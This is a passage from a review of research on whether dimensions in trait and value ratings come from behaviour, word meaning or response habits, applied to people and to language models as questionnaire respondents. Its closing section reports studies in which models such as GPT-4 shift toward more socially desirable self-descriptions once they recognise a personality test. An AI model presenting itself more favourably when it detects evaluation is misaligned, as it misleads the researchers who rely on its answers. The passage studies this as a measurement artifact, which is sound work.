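The family members who agreed most often also disagreed most often, perhaps because they talked more. In the ratings, however, agreeing and disagreeing became opposites, as they are in the dictionary. This is what the hypothesis predicts. But four people is a very small sample. Comparing their order on two behaviors involves only six pairs of people, and a few more remarks from one person could have changed several entries in the table.

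### Whether the records are a fair standard

The test assumes that the records are accurate and that any mismatch is an error in the ratings. Block, Weiss and Thorne objected in 1979 that the correlations between behaviors depend heavily on how researchers define the behaviors, and that counting acts is a poor way to measure a complex trait. In a count of unkind acts, for example, a serious betrayal has the same weight as a forgotten birthday. Shweder and D'Andrade agreed that counts might make a bad personality test, but said they needed something simple and direct to check memory against.

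Noise can also make the correlations in the records too low. If half of the variation in each of two counts is chance, a true correlation of .60 between the behaviors will appear as .30. Romer and Revelle cite Seymour Epstein, who found in 1979 that behavior looks considerably more stable when researchers average over many observations.

Their main objection is that the usual way of recording behavior hides relationships between traits. Observers typically choose the one label that fits an act best, so that label scores one and every other label scores zero. Suppose there are eight labels, including "dominant" and "arrogant", and eight people who each show a different one. "Dominant" and "arrogant" then correlate at −.14 (−1/7), because anyone counted as dominant is not counted as arrogant. If observers instead rate how well every label fits each of the same acts, a dominant act also gets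 a fairly high score for arrogance, and the correlation is about .67.

Romer and Revelle tested this with eight graduate students, who read 32 sentences about eight fictional men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting." Four students chose the best of eight trait labels for each sentence, and the other four rated each sentence on all eight traits. Everyone then rated the men from memory. The researchers compared the resulting tables with a theoretical table of how the eight traits relate in meaning.

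| Tables compared | One label per sentence | Ratings on all eight traits |
|---|---|---|
| Memory ratings and meaning | .67 | .63 |
| Immediate records and meaning | .40 | .71 |
| Immediate records and memory ratings | .45 | .91 |

The pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had reported appeared when raters chose one label, but not when they gave full ratings. With full ratings, the immediate records matched meaning slightly better than the memory ratings did. Romer and Revelle conclude that meaning affects how people first interpret an act, and that memory then preserves that interpretation. If so, the match between memory and meaning should be roughly the match between meaning and the immediate records multiplied by the match between those records and memory, which is .71 × .91, or .65. The observed figure was .63.

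This is good evidence that the recording method can create apparent distortion, but weaker evidence that it did so in the seven studies. The sentences already contained trait words, so the students never had to decide whether a tone of voice or a gesture counted as self-confident. The objection also fits the videotape study less well, because its observers could apply more than one label to an act. Romer and Revelle suspect that the observers seldom did so, since correlations between similar categories averaged −.17 in the records, compared with .31 in the ratings.

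In defending ratings, they also concede much of the critics' point about structure. If meaning shapes the immediate records too, those records can't provide independent evidence that dominant behavior and arrogant behavior go together. Romer and Revelle accept that meaning partly determines the structure of personality items, and take this as a sign that raters are using the words correctly. Similarly, the lengths of 50 rooms in feet correlate perfectly with their lengths in meters. That correlation follows from the definitions of the units and isn't evidence about architecture, but the measurements are still accurate.

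Peter Borkenau, a psychologist who studied how acts relate to traits, offered a similar explanation, that a single act can be an instance of several traits. Offering to lead a group of strangers up a mountain is both bold and sociable, so a person who does such things often will deserve high ratings on both. The ratings will correlate across people even if raters remember accurately. GPLA's scores for related values could correlate for the same reason.

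### Verbs and adjectives

Semin and Greenslade expected meaning to influence judgments about adjectives much more than judgments about verbs. They argue that verbs such as "joke" and "criticize" describe what a person does on a particular occasion, while adjectives such as "lively" interpret the person. The same person can agree and disagree within a minute, but calling someone both reserved and lively is nearly a contradiction.

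In their experiment, 30 students in Mannheim judged how similar in meaning 16 words were. Another 225 imagined a person in a situation and judged how often that person would do ten things and how well six adjectives applied. The person was a typical introvert, a typical extravert or someone unspecified. The situation was a pub, a seminar, an ice hockey match, a demonstration or everyday life in general. Each of the 15 combinations was judged by 15 students.

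The correlations among the adjectives matched similarity of meaning at .83 on average, while those among the verbs matched it at only .24. Judgments about verbs were also more sensitive to the situation, which affected eight of the ten verbs but only one of the six adjectives.

The result for adjectives is even more striking because the researchers computed the correlations separately within each combination, so all 15 students had read the same description. There were no real people to compare, and the ratings differed only because the students imagined the person or used the scales differently, yet the adjectives still fell into an orderly structure. A language model that answers the same prompt many times produces much the same kind of data.

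The experiment involved no real behavior, so its result for verbs does not show that people remember specific acts accurately. Semin and Greenslade mention their own unpublished study, in which memory ratings that used only verbs closely matched recorded behavior, but Shweder and D'Andrade's videotape study also used verbs and found the opposite. The effect of abstract words is clearer, and value words such as "fairness" and "tradition" are at least as abstract as the adjectives in the experiment.

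### Where similarity of meaning comes from

The three-table test assumes that judgments of similarity are purely about language. Gara and Rosenberg challenged this in 1981. Their study, as Semin and Greenslade describe it, found that such judgments depend on both the features that two words share and the judge's beliefs about how often the traits occur together. If those beliefs come partly from experience, the similarity table already contains some information about people. Ratings could then match it because both reflect how people behave.

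Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, favor an explanation of this kind. They expect judgments about words to give a simplified picture of the differences people encounter in one another. To compare judgments about words with judgments about people, they used the same 57 scales for both, such as bold–timid and warm–cold. Four judges rated the similarity in meaning between 114 trait words and the scales. For the judgments about people, 157 students in Oregon rated themselves, and 126 students at Swarthmore College rated themselves, someone they liked, and someone they disliked.

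Peabody and Goldberg found the five familiar personality factors in both ratings of people and word judgments. They compared corresponding factors on an index where 1 means that two factors have the same pattern of loadings. The average was about .75 whether they compared two sets of ratings, two sets of word judgments, or one of each. Word judgments therefore resembled ratings of people about as closely as separate sets of ratings resembled one another. Either account can explain this substantial match.

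The differences between the two kinds of data are more informative. Two of the four judges saw connections among many of the words, and their judgments produced essentially three broad factors. The word judgments also contained a sixth factor, which Peabody and Goldberg called Values, with scales such as honest–dishonest, moral–immoral and fair–unfair. No sixth factor appeared consistently in the ratings of people, so these students did not reliably use the values dimension in their language to distinguish real people.

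The size of a factor also depended on who was being rated. Agreeableness accounted for 13% of the variation among liked acquaintances and 11% among disliked ones, but 23% when Peabody and Goldberg combined the two groups. The words and their meanings did not change, so meaning alone can't explain the increase. Real differences in agreeableness between the two groups would explain it, but so would a tendency for raters to judge people less favorably because they dislike them.

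### What the dispute settled about scores

Most of this argument concerned the structure of trait ratings. Word meaning can't explain why several raters independently consider Anna more talkative than Ben. McCrae and Costa (1987), in *Validation of the five-factor model of personality across instruments and observers*, analyzed 738 ratings of 275 adults by people who knew them. Agreement among raters ranged from .30 to .65 across scales, and the average ratings correlated with the adults' self-reports at .25 to .62.

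Shared vocabulary alone would not easily produce this much agreement. But agreement does not prove that the ratings are accurate, since raters may share a stereotype or repeat the same gossip, and Newcomb's camp observers agreed about behavior they had never seen. Romer and Revelle point out that the observers' guesses may have been reasonable, because a boy who is untidy wherever anyone sees him probably leaves his bed unmade too. Newcomb did not provide the data needed to check these guesses.

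Newcomb's study provides a more direct check because it compared ratings with recorded behavior. The ratings greatly exaggerated how closely different behaviors went together, but they correlated at .41 on average with how often observers had recorded those behaviors, so the raters knew something about which boys did what. A close match between the structure of ratings and the meaning of the trait words therefore does not show that the scores carry no information about behavior.

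The reverse can also happen. One student in Romer and Revelle's experiment largely forgot which fictional man had done what, so the student's ratings from memory correlated at only .11 with the student's immediate ratings. Yet the tables of correlations among the traits from the two sets of ratings matched at .92, because the student still knew how the traits were related.

D'Andrade himself later used questionnaires to study values. In research published in 2008, he compared American students, Vietnamese refugees in the United States and people in Japan. According to Shweder, the same dimensions appeared in all three groups, including altruism versus self-interest, and the groups' average priorities differed very little. D'Andrade granted that people sometimes respond differently to a word than to the thing it names. Someone who rates peace and quiet highly may dislike having a lot of it.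 But he thought that observing behavior could not replace questionnaires, because watching people smoke does not show whether they think smoking is good.

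## How word meaning could produce the dimensions in language models

Shweder and D'Andrade had to ask people how similar two words were. Software can now estimate this from text, so researchers can compare the wording of a whole questionnaire with the answers of thousands of people. These comparisons give the semantic criticism better support than it had in 1979. The criticism may also apply more strongly to language models than to people, because models learn about values mainly from text.

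### Predicting people's answers from the questions

Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will also rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" as very true. The answers agree because of what the sentences mean, so the second answer adds no information. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues argue in *Predicting Survey Responses* (2014) that many questionnaires work in a similar way. Nobody can tell from the text whether an employee will agree with "I like to work here", but an employee who does will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job". Under their semantic theory of survey response, correlations between items come largely from overlap in meaning.

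Arnulf and colleagues estimated the similarity of every pair of items with two kinds of software. One places words close together if they occur in similar texts, and the other looks words up in WordNet, a database of word meanings that linguists compiled. The table shows how much of the variation in the correlations between people's answers these estimates explained.

| Respondents | Subject of the questionnaires | Text similarity | Text similarity and scale membership |
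|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 employees of a financial company | Leadership | 79% | 86% |
| 255 employees of a research agency | Leadership, motivation, work outcomes | 53% | 68% |
| 981 employees of the Norwegian armed forces | Leadership, commitment, work outcomes | 47% | 87% |
| 5,332 business students | Big Five personality | 0.4% | – |

The figures for leadership depend on human judgment as well as the wording of the items. The software can't tell a statement from its denial, and rates "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. The researchers therefore used leadership theory to decide in advance which pairs of items should get a minus sign. In the financial company, 264 of the 990 pairs correlated negatively, and the researchers had identified 255 of them. The last column also uses the questionnaire designers' grouping of the items. Even so, a simple text comparison accounted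 for about half of the variation or more in three separate samples.

Arnulf and colleagues add that a good fit in confirmatory factor analysis does not rule out word meaning as the source of the dimensions, since items with overlapping meanings easily produce one. The leadership questionnaire that text predicted best also had the best fit (CFI = .93). But the pattern is only rough, because the personality test, which text could not predict at all, fitted as well as the armed forces data (both .85).

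The failure with personality items could mean that people's answers to them contain information that the wording lacks. It could also mean the software was too crude, and results from newer models suggest this was at least part of the reason. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) first trained an existing embedding model on about 570,000 pairs of sentences so that it would give contradictory sentences negative similarities. They then trained it on 74,339 pairs of questionnaire items and the correlations between people's answers to them. On new items, mostly about personality, its predictions correlated at .67 with the observed correlations, compared with .19 before the extra training.

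In a further test, 387 people answered 246 items from several branches of psychology. After adjustment for sampling error, the predicted correlations correlated with the actual ones at .59 for single items and .84 for whole scales. The original embedding model reached only .33 and .50. Accuracy varied by topic, from .34 for attitudes to .75 for items about work.

The .84 measures how much a computer can infer from a questionnaire's text, but not how much meaning alone determines. The trained model had seen how people answer, so it could have learned that anxious people often sleep badly, which is a fact about people rather than words. This distinction matters less when the respondent is a language model, because a model that has read about anxious people could give matching answers on anxiety and sleep even though it never sleeps.

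Recent embedding models do better than the older software, even without training on people's answers. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) compared the text similarity of 50 Big Five items with the correlations between 874,434 people's answers to them. The two measures correlated at .46, so text similarity accounted for about 21% of the variation. Results still depend heavily on the choice of model. In *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026) used the personality inventory on which Arnulf and colleagues had failed. They tried to predict how strongly its scales correlate with those of a clinical questionnaire, ignoring the direction of the correlation. In English, one version of a small model accounted for 1% of the variation and another version of the same model accounted for 49%. A weak result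 from one embedding model is therefore poor evidence that meaning has little influence.

### Factor analysis with no respondents

Researchers can also factor-analyze a questionnaire without collecting answers, by using similarities between the items' embeddings in place of correlations between answers. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower for less similar texts.

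When Yanitski and Westbury did this with the 50 Big Five items, the rules for choosing the number of factors were evenly split between five and six, and they kept five. They compared these with the factors in people's answers, using an index of congruence on which 1 means the same pattern of loadings. The best match was .92, for openness, and the worst was .52, for agreeableness. Two of the text factors mixed extraversion items with agreeableness items, perhaps because both describe warmth and sociability. The embeddings also captured opposites poorly. Items describing opposite ends of the same trait had an average similarity of .58, almost the same as the .57 for items about different traits.

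Opposites are central to Schwartz's circle of values, which makes it a hard case for this method. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, embedded the 57 items of his revised portrait questionnaire, which covers 19 values. To bring out the opposites, they subtracted the average of the 57 embeddings from each one, which removes what the items have in common. The similarities between values then correlated at .74 with those in data from people in 49 countries. The average alpha was .77, compared with .70 for people and about zero for random numbers. A two-dimensional map of the values was roughly circular, with universalism far from power and self-direction far from conformity.

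Pellert and colleagues treat each number in an embedding as if it were one person's rating, which makes subtracting the average embedding the same correction that Schwartz recommends for people. In the four-word example, that correction turned a correlation of .1 into −.8. Some of the opposition on the embedding map therefore comes from the subtraction, although the item texts still determine which values are opposite each other.

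The embedding model's training text may also have included the questionnaire or discussions of Schwartz's theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they gave the model no information about the structure they were looking for. But embeddings could reflect associations from the theory without that information.

Value words are shorter than questionnaire items, and the closest precedent for studying them uses single trait words. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon put each word into a sentence about someone's personality, left blanks beside it, and analyzed the numbers a language model assigned to the blanks. The resulting structure was much the same across models and word lists of up to 18,000 terms, but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently.

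A match between texts and answers might reflect only repeated phrases, since items on one scale often share stock wording. Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, tested this possibility on three questionnaires, including a survey of 617 people connected with industrial parks. They removed words that appeared in at least half of the items, and separately adjusted for shared words, shared letter sequences and length. They also had a language model rewrite each item 30 times without the stock phrases, and averaged the embeddings of the rewrites. In all three questionnaires, items meant for the same factor remained more similar to one another than to other items.

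So the structure does not depend on the exact words. But a paraphrase keeps the same idea, so "treating people evenly" is still close in meaning to "justice." A much stronger test is to rewrite an item so that it no longer reveals which trait it measures. Feng and colleagues warn that a resemblance between the structures of the texts and the answers is not evidence that a questionnaire is valid.

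People's answers also contain structure that the texts lack. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in the answers but not in the texts, probably because they occur together in people without being similar in meaning. In another study, of character strengths in 31,697 people, every proposed set of factors that fitted the texts also fitted the answers, but so did about half of the sets that did not fit the texts.

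### From a map of meaning to a table of correlations

A short derivation shows how similarity of meaning can turn into correlations between ratings. Suppose that model *i* gives item *j* the rating

*x*<sub>ij</sub> = *μ*<sub>j</sub> + *g*<sub>i</sub> · *s*<sub>j</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

Here *μ*<sub>j</sub> is the item's average rating across models, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is noise. The item's position in meaning, *s*<sub>j</sub>, is a list of numbers like an embedding. The model's leaning, *g*<sub>i</sub>, is a list of the same length, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A leaning is anything that moves a model's ratings up in one region of meaning and down in another. It could be a disposition, a writing style, an assigned role or random variation in a single run.

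Covariance measures how far two items rise and fall together, before any adjustment for how much each one varies. The averages *μ*<sub>j</sub> are the same for every model, so they drop out, and so does the noise if it is independent from item to item. For two different items *j* and *k*, this leaves

covariance = *s*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup> *Σ* *s*<sub>k</sub>

where *Σ* is the table of variances and covariances of the leanings. If the leanings are random and vary equally in all directions, with variance *σ*², this becomes *σ*²(*s*<sub>j</sub> · *s*<sub>k</sub>). With the positions of all the items as the rows of a table *S*, the shared covariance is *σ*²*SS*<sup>T</sup>, and *SS*<sup>T</sup> is the table of similarities in meaning.

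For the four words, two directions of meaning are enough:

| | Fair dealing | Daring |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | .893 | .056 |
| Justice | .893 | .056 |
| Boldness | .056 | .893 |
| Adventure | .056 | .893 |

If the leanings have a variance of 1 in each direction and the noise has a variance of .2, the covariance of fairness and justice is .893² + .056², or .8, and that of fairness and boldness is 2 × .893 × .056, or .1. Each word's total variance is .8 + .2 = 1, so these covariances are also correlations, and they match those in the original four-word table. A model with a leaning of 1 towards fair dealing and −.5 towards daring would rate fairness and justice about .87 above average and the other two words about .39 below, apart from noise. Factor analysis would find a justice dimension and a daring dimension in any large group of such models, whatever the source of their leanings.

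The word-meaning explanation assumes that models' leanings vary equally in all directions. If models differed in daring but not in fair dealing, boldness and adventure would still correlate at .8, but the correlation between fairness and justice would fall to about .02. The justice dimension would disappear even though the words' meanings had not changed. A dimension that is clear in the table of meaning but missing from the answers is therefore evidence about the respondents. Peabody and Goldberg found this difference in people. Their judgments about words contained a values factor that did not appear consistently in their ratings of one another.

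*COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) derives the same result for psychiatric questionnaires that software fills in by comparing a person's speech with each item. When Lin simulated speech that contained no information about the speakers' symptoms, the correlations between items still matched the true structure of the symptoms at .47. The true structure in this simulation partly resembled the wording of the items, as it does in real surveys, so the software could reproduce some of it from the wording alone.

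Lin then analyzed clinical interviews with 275 people, using 25 items on depression and post-traumatic stress. In the larger of two samples, the table from the interviews correlated at .68 with the similarity of the items' wording and at .42 with the table from people's own answers. Adjusting for wording reduced the second correlation to .03. Lin also found no structure beyond the wording in a stricter test, though simulations suggest that this test would detect structure of moderate strength only 15% of the time.

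The match between the interviews and people's own answers also remained when Lin gave each participant someone else's answers, because swapping whole sets of answers doesn't change the correlations among them. Agreement between scores, however, does depend on matching each interview to the right person. One version of the software produced depression scores that correlated at .54 with the participants' own, so the scores contained some information about individuals, as the ratings in Newcomb's camp study did.

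GPLA uses a similar procedure, since ValueLlama scores a model's advice against the names of values. Lin's results suggest that the influence of wording depends heavily on the scorer. The table from the interviews correlated at about .73 with wording when it was made with plain embeddings. The correlation was .29 with software that estimates whether a statement supports or contradicts an item, as ValueLlama does for values. Wording therefore probably influences GPLA's dimensions less than it would if GPLA compared embeddings.

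### Where differences between models come in

If every model had the same leaning, *g*<sub>i</sub> · *s*<sub>j</sub> would be the same for all of them and would only shift the item's average. Models' ratings of an item would then differ only by noise, and ratings of fairness and justice would not correlate across models, however close the words are in meaning. Shared meaning alone therefore can't produce a dimension on which models differ, so the semantic account also needs a source of variation between models.

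The leanings behind these correlations could be random. Suppose that each run of a model starts with a new random leaning and then answers consistently with it. Averaging 25 runs per model would shrink the differences between models to a fifth of their size, but it would shrink the noise equally, so fairness and justice would still correlate at .8. The correlations would be the same whether or not a model's leanings lasted from one run to the next. Repeated testing can distinguish these cases, and the recognizable profiles that Shao and colleagues found suggest that some part of the leanings is stable, although that part may be a style of answering.

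Lists of words can produce dimensions even without a leaning of this kind, because each word a model chooses depends on the words it has already written. Suppose one model starts half of its lists with "fairness" and the other half with "boldness". It adds "justice" after "fairness" nine times out of ten, and "adventure" after "boldness" just as often. Across the lists, the presence of "fairness" correlates at .90 with that of "justice", while "fairness" and "boldness" never appear together. Factor analysis would produce a strong dimension running from fairness to boldness, although all the data come from one model with one set of habits. The same could happen in ValueLex's word lists.

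Ratings have this problem too if a model answers all the items in one reply. Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item separately, which removes the effect of earlier answers but not the effect of a role or style that the model brings to every item.

Real dispositions would also produce dimensions that match word meaning. If the leaning in the equation is a tendency to treat people evenly, and models report it accurately, the correlations are the same as before. A close match between value dimensions and embeddings therefore weakens the argument that such orderly dimensions would be unlikely without dispositions, but it is not evidence against dispositions.

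Evidence from language models' own answers does not clearly favor the semantic account. Plisiecki and colleagues used the wording of 1,324 items to predict how closely models' answers to each item followed the large component shared by their questionnaires. The predictions correlated with the observed values at only .26, accounting for about 7% of the variation, even in the data used to fit them. Items about bodily symptoms and distress tended to have higher correlations with the component, and items about organizations and hospitality lower ones. This is a poor result for the semantic account, but the method looked for a single direction in word meaning. It did not test the derivation's prediction that items with similar meanings get similar answers.

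### An audit of models as survey respondents

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared language models with people on the same questionnaires. They had answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, profiles of 100 of these employees and asked the models to answer as each person would. The profiles included details such as age, education and role, but not the employees' answers.

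Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the factors using the same index of congruence as Yanitski and Westbury. Its raw values are misleading here because the analyst first pairs the factors that match best, and some will match by luck. They therefore shuffled the item labels in each model's results 500 times and repeated the comparison. They counted a model's factors as a match only if their congruence was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffled versions.

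| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |

Seven models failed on work performance, all because their factor analyses had no usable solution. Engagement had the highest raw congruence, but ten models did no better than chance on it, including one that reached .856. Chance matches are probably common on the last three questionnaires because a single general factor dominates people's answers to them. When most items load similarly, exchanging their labels changes little.

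Studies of value dimensions need this kind of correction whenever they report that one structure resembles another. For example, Pellert and colleagues rotated their map of values to fit the human one as closely as possible before reporting congruences of .88 and .82, and some of that agreement would arise with any map.

The audit also combined several kinds of resemblance into one score, including the spread of answers, the correlations between items and the differences between groups of employees. The best model scored .81. A statistical procedure that used no language model and learned the pattern of answers from the other 163 employees scored .82, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored .89. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that measures such as alpha and congruence depend more on the questionnaire than on who answers it. The statistical procedure had the advantage of seeing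 human answers, while the models had to infer the structure from the questions, the profiles and their training. Most models still recovered a good part of it.

The models also exaggerated the correlations in people's answers. Two thirds of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire correlated too strongly in the models' answers to count as separate, compared with a third in people's. The models used less of the rating scale, and alpha was higher than in people for 79% of the combinations of model and subscale. For four of seven chains in which one attitude might affect another through a third, the models' pooled answers showed a significant indirect effect and the employees' answers did not.

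A respondent with little to go on except the meaning of the items would produce answers like these. But the audit did not measure how similar the items were in meaning, and it suggests other explanations. A model may reduce a profile to one impression, such as "hardworking", and rate everything favorable highly, or it may repeat one number for similarly worded items. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, since no model could recall more than 4.7% of the Lithuanian items nearly word for word, and recall was unrelated to the overall score. The models may still have read about the questionnaires in English.

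Changing the assigned profile from employee to manager also moved the scores by about half a standard deviation, close to the difference between real managers and other staff. The models had therefore learned something about how groups of people differ, as well as which questions are alike. Both kinds of knowledge could shape the dimensions researchers find when they ask models to answer in assigned roles.

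## A third view: the dimensions reflect habits of answering and self-presentation

Value ratings can also correlate across models because some models tend to give high numbers whatever the question, or because some describe themselves more flatteringly than others. Researchers now have direct evidence of both habits.

The simplest way to detect a preference for high numbers is to ask about a trait in both directions. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, because agreement indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A respondent who answers based on the content should agree with one and disagree with the other. But in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues found that language models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

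### Separating traits from response habits

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this check into a measurement. They describe respondent *i*'s answer to item *j* as

*x*<sub>ij</sub> = *m* + *k*<sub>j</sub>(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *m*) + *b*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ*<sub>i</sub> is the respondent's level of the trait, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is noise. The response habit, *b*<sub>i</sub>, is positive for respondents who lean towards the high end. The sign *k*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones, so the trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the habit pushes them the same way. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

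forward mean = *θ*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>i</sub>

reverse mean = 2*m* − *θ*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>i</sub>

If traits and habits are independent across respondents, the covariance of the two means is the variance of *b* minus the variance of *θ*. It is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in the habit. Each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two, so the correlation between the means, *r*, also gives the habit's share of the differences between respondents:

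share = (1 + *r*) / 2

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models trained to follow instructions, presenting each item in a new conversation. They compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people.

| Trait | Correlation in people | Correlation in models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
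| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

Models that agreed more with the forward-keyed items also agreed more with the reverse-keyed ones, whereas people who agreed more with one kind agreed less with the other. By the formula above, the response habit accounts for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% of those between people. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number to every item lowers the models' correlations only to between .55 and .74.

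These percentages describe differences between models, so they would be just as high if every model had the same strong trait. But in this study, the models' estimated trait levels were mostly near the midpoint of the scale.

### How the choice of items can create a profile

Suppose a fairness scale, answered from 1 to 5, has forward-keyed items such as "I share things out evenly" and reverse-keyed items such as "I favor people I like". Model A tends to agree with statements and Model B tends to disagree, but they are about equally fair. Before scoring, researchers subtract each reverse-keyed answer from 6, so a high score always means more fairness.

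| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trait level | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Response habit | +.8 | −.6 |
| Average answer to forward-keyed items | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Average answer to reverse-keyed items | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Score from forward-keyed items only | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Score from reverse-keyed items only | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Score from equal numbers of both | 3.2 | 3.4 |

A researcher could make Model A look much fairer by using only forward-keyed items, or Model B by using only reverse-keyed items. Only the balanced scale recovers the small true difference between them. Meyer and colleagues found shifts of this kind in the real profiles, including those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus.

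A response habit also raises internal consistency. Suppose that, across many models, the trait has a variance of .1, the habit .5 and the noise .4. Two forward-keyed items then correlate at .6, and ten of them have an alpha of .94. If five of the ten are reverse-keyed instead, each forward-keyed item correlates at −.4 with each rescored reverse-keyed item, and alpha falls to .32. Since the models are the same in both cases, most of the original .94 came from the habit.

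In a factor analysis of the ten balanced items before rescoring, the largest dimension would reflect the answering habit. It would account for 54% of the variation, and all ten items would load on it in the same direction. The trait would appear as a second dimension, accounting for 14%. A researcher who kept only the first dimension and named it after the questionnaire would mistake the habit for the trait.

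The real data follow this pattern closely. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five personality scales, for a total of 29 instruments. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated at .61 on average, and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. On balanced scales, the average correlation was close to zero. Across the instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −.41 for people.

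The instruments included choices between gambles as well as self-reports. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that prefers the label "B" will appear to prefer risk. Behavioral tasks therefore have the same problem as questionnaires unless they vary which option expresses the trait.

### Whether more capable models have the same habit

Among the 46 open-weight models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the habit was only slightly weaker in larger models. The correlations between size and the strength of the habit ranged from −.14 to −.25, and none was statistically significant. The habit was weaker in the ten proprietary models. It was typically as small as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that samples with many small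 models will exaggerate the problem.

Part of the difficulty may be that questionnaires written for people suit models badly. "I like to go to parties" has no obvious meaning for a chatbot. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found in *Personality Without Persons?* that Big Five items, once reworded, could represent the traits adequately for models. They then gave the best of five candidate questionnaires to 244 models. Differences between models still accounted for only 3% of the total variation in scores, and four of the five traits correlated so highly (.92 or more) that they were practically one. Contreras found five dimensions with an instrument written for language models, so this merging of traits is not inevitable.

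### One component across 45 questionnaires

A response tendency can also connect questionnaires on different subjects. Plisiecki and colleagues found an example, a component that accounted for nearly half of the variance in the questionnaire scores. The next largest component accounted for only 12.0%. Thirty-two of the 45 questionnaires had correlations with the largest component above .50 or below −.50.

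To identify the component, they also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. This reduced the variance of the answers by about 61%, and the items with the largest reductions included several about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave extra weight to items with large reductions correlated with the component at .86. Some agreement was likely because the score and the component both used the same original answers, but the result fits the idea that models differ partly in whether they claim human experiences as their own.

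Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, then rated 300 items on six properties. Plisiecki and colleagues used the ratings to predict how strongly each item was associated with the component. When all six properties were analyzed together, inner-life content had a positive coefficient (.23) and social desirability had a larger negative one (−.41). The other four had no clear effect.

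The six properties together accounted for only 22.1% of the variation between items. Some items about worry and loneliness had some of the strongest negative associations, even though they plainly concern inner experience. The component also does not simply reflect which company developed the model, since GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score of all 50 models (−10.3) while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4.

The habit that Meyer and colleagues measured may reflect differences in how readily models claim inner experience. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are opposites, but both describe someone with feelings. A model that denies having feelings might reject both, while one that speaks as if it had them might accept both. The equation would treat either pattern as unrelated to content, even though the model was responding to what the items had in common. This interpretation would also explain why some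 models tend to agree with items and others tend to disagree. But it can't explain a preference for a gamble labeled "B", so at least part of the habit must concern the answer options themselves.

### Making a good impression

Reverse-keyed items do not reveal a respondent who is trying to look good. A model that presents itself as calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", as a calm respondent would. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts social desirability as part of the trait.

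Researchers first measured this tendency by changing how many questions a model saw at once. In 2023, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, 2024). As the batches grew from one item to 20, its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a five-point scale and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations. When shown five items, GPT-4 identified the source as a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling it the source directly shifted its scores about as much as showing it five items.

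Some of this shift may have been a tendency to agree, since it averaged .76 points when all the items were positively worded and .37 when all were reversed. Averaging the two figures cancels a simple tendency to agree and leaves about .57 points, so most of the shift was probably toward socially desirable answers. Scores were fairly close to the midpoint when items were presented one at a time. Meyer and colleagues also presented items this way, so their main results may come from conditions that bring out little social desirability.

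Isolated questions may not yield honest answers. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, had four models answer health questionnaires as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the answers were more favorable when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's average depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. The general population averages about 3, so the more favorable score was also more realistic. O'Malley cautions that the design can't separate an attempt to look good from other effects of seeing the items together.

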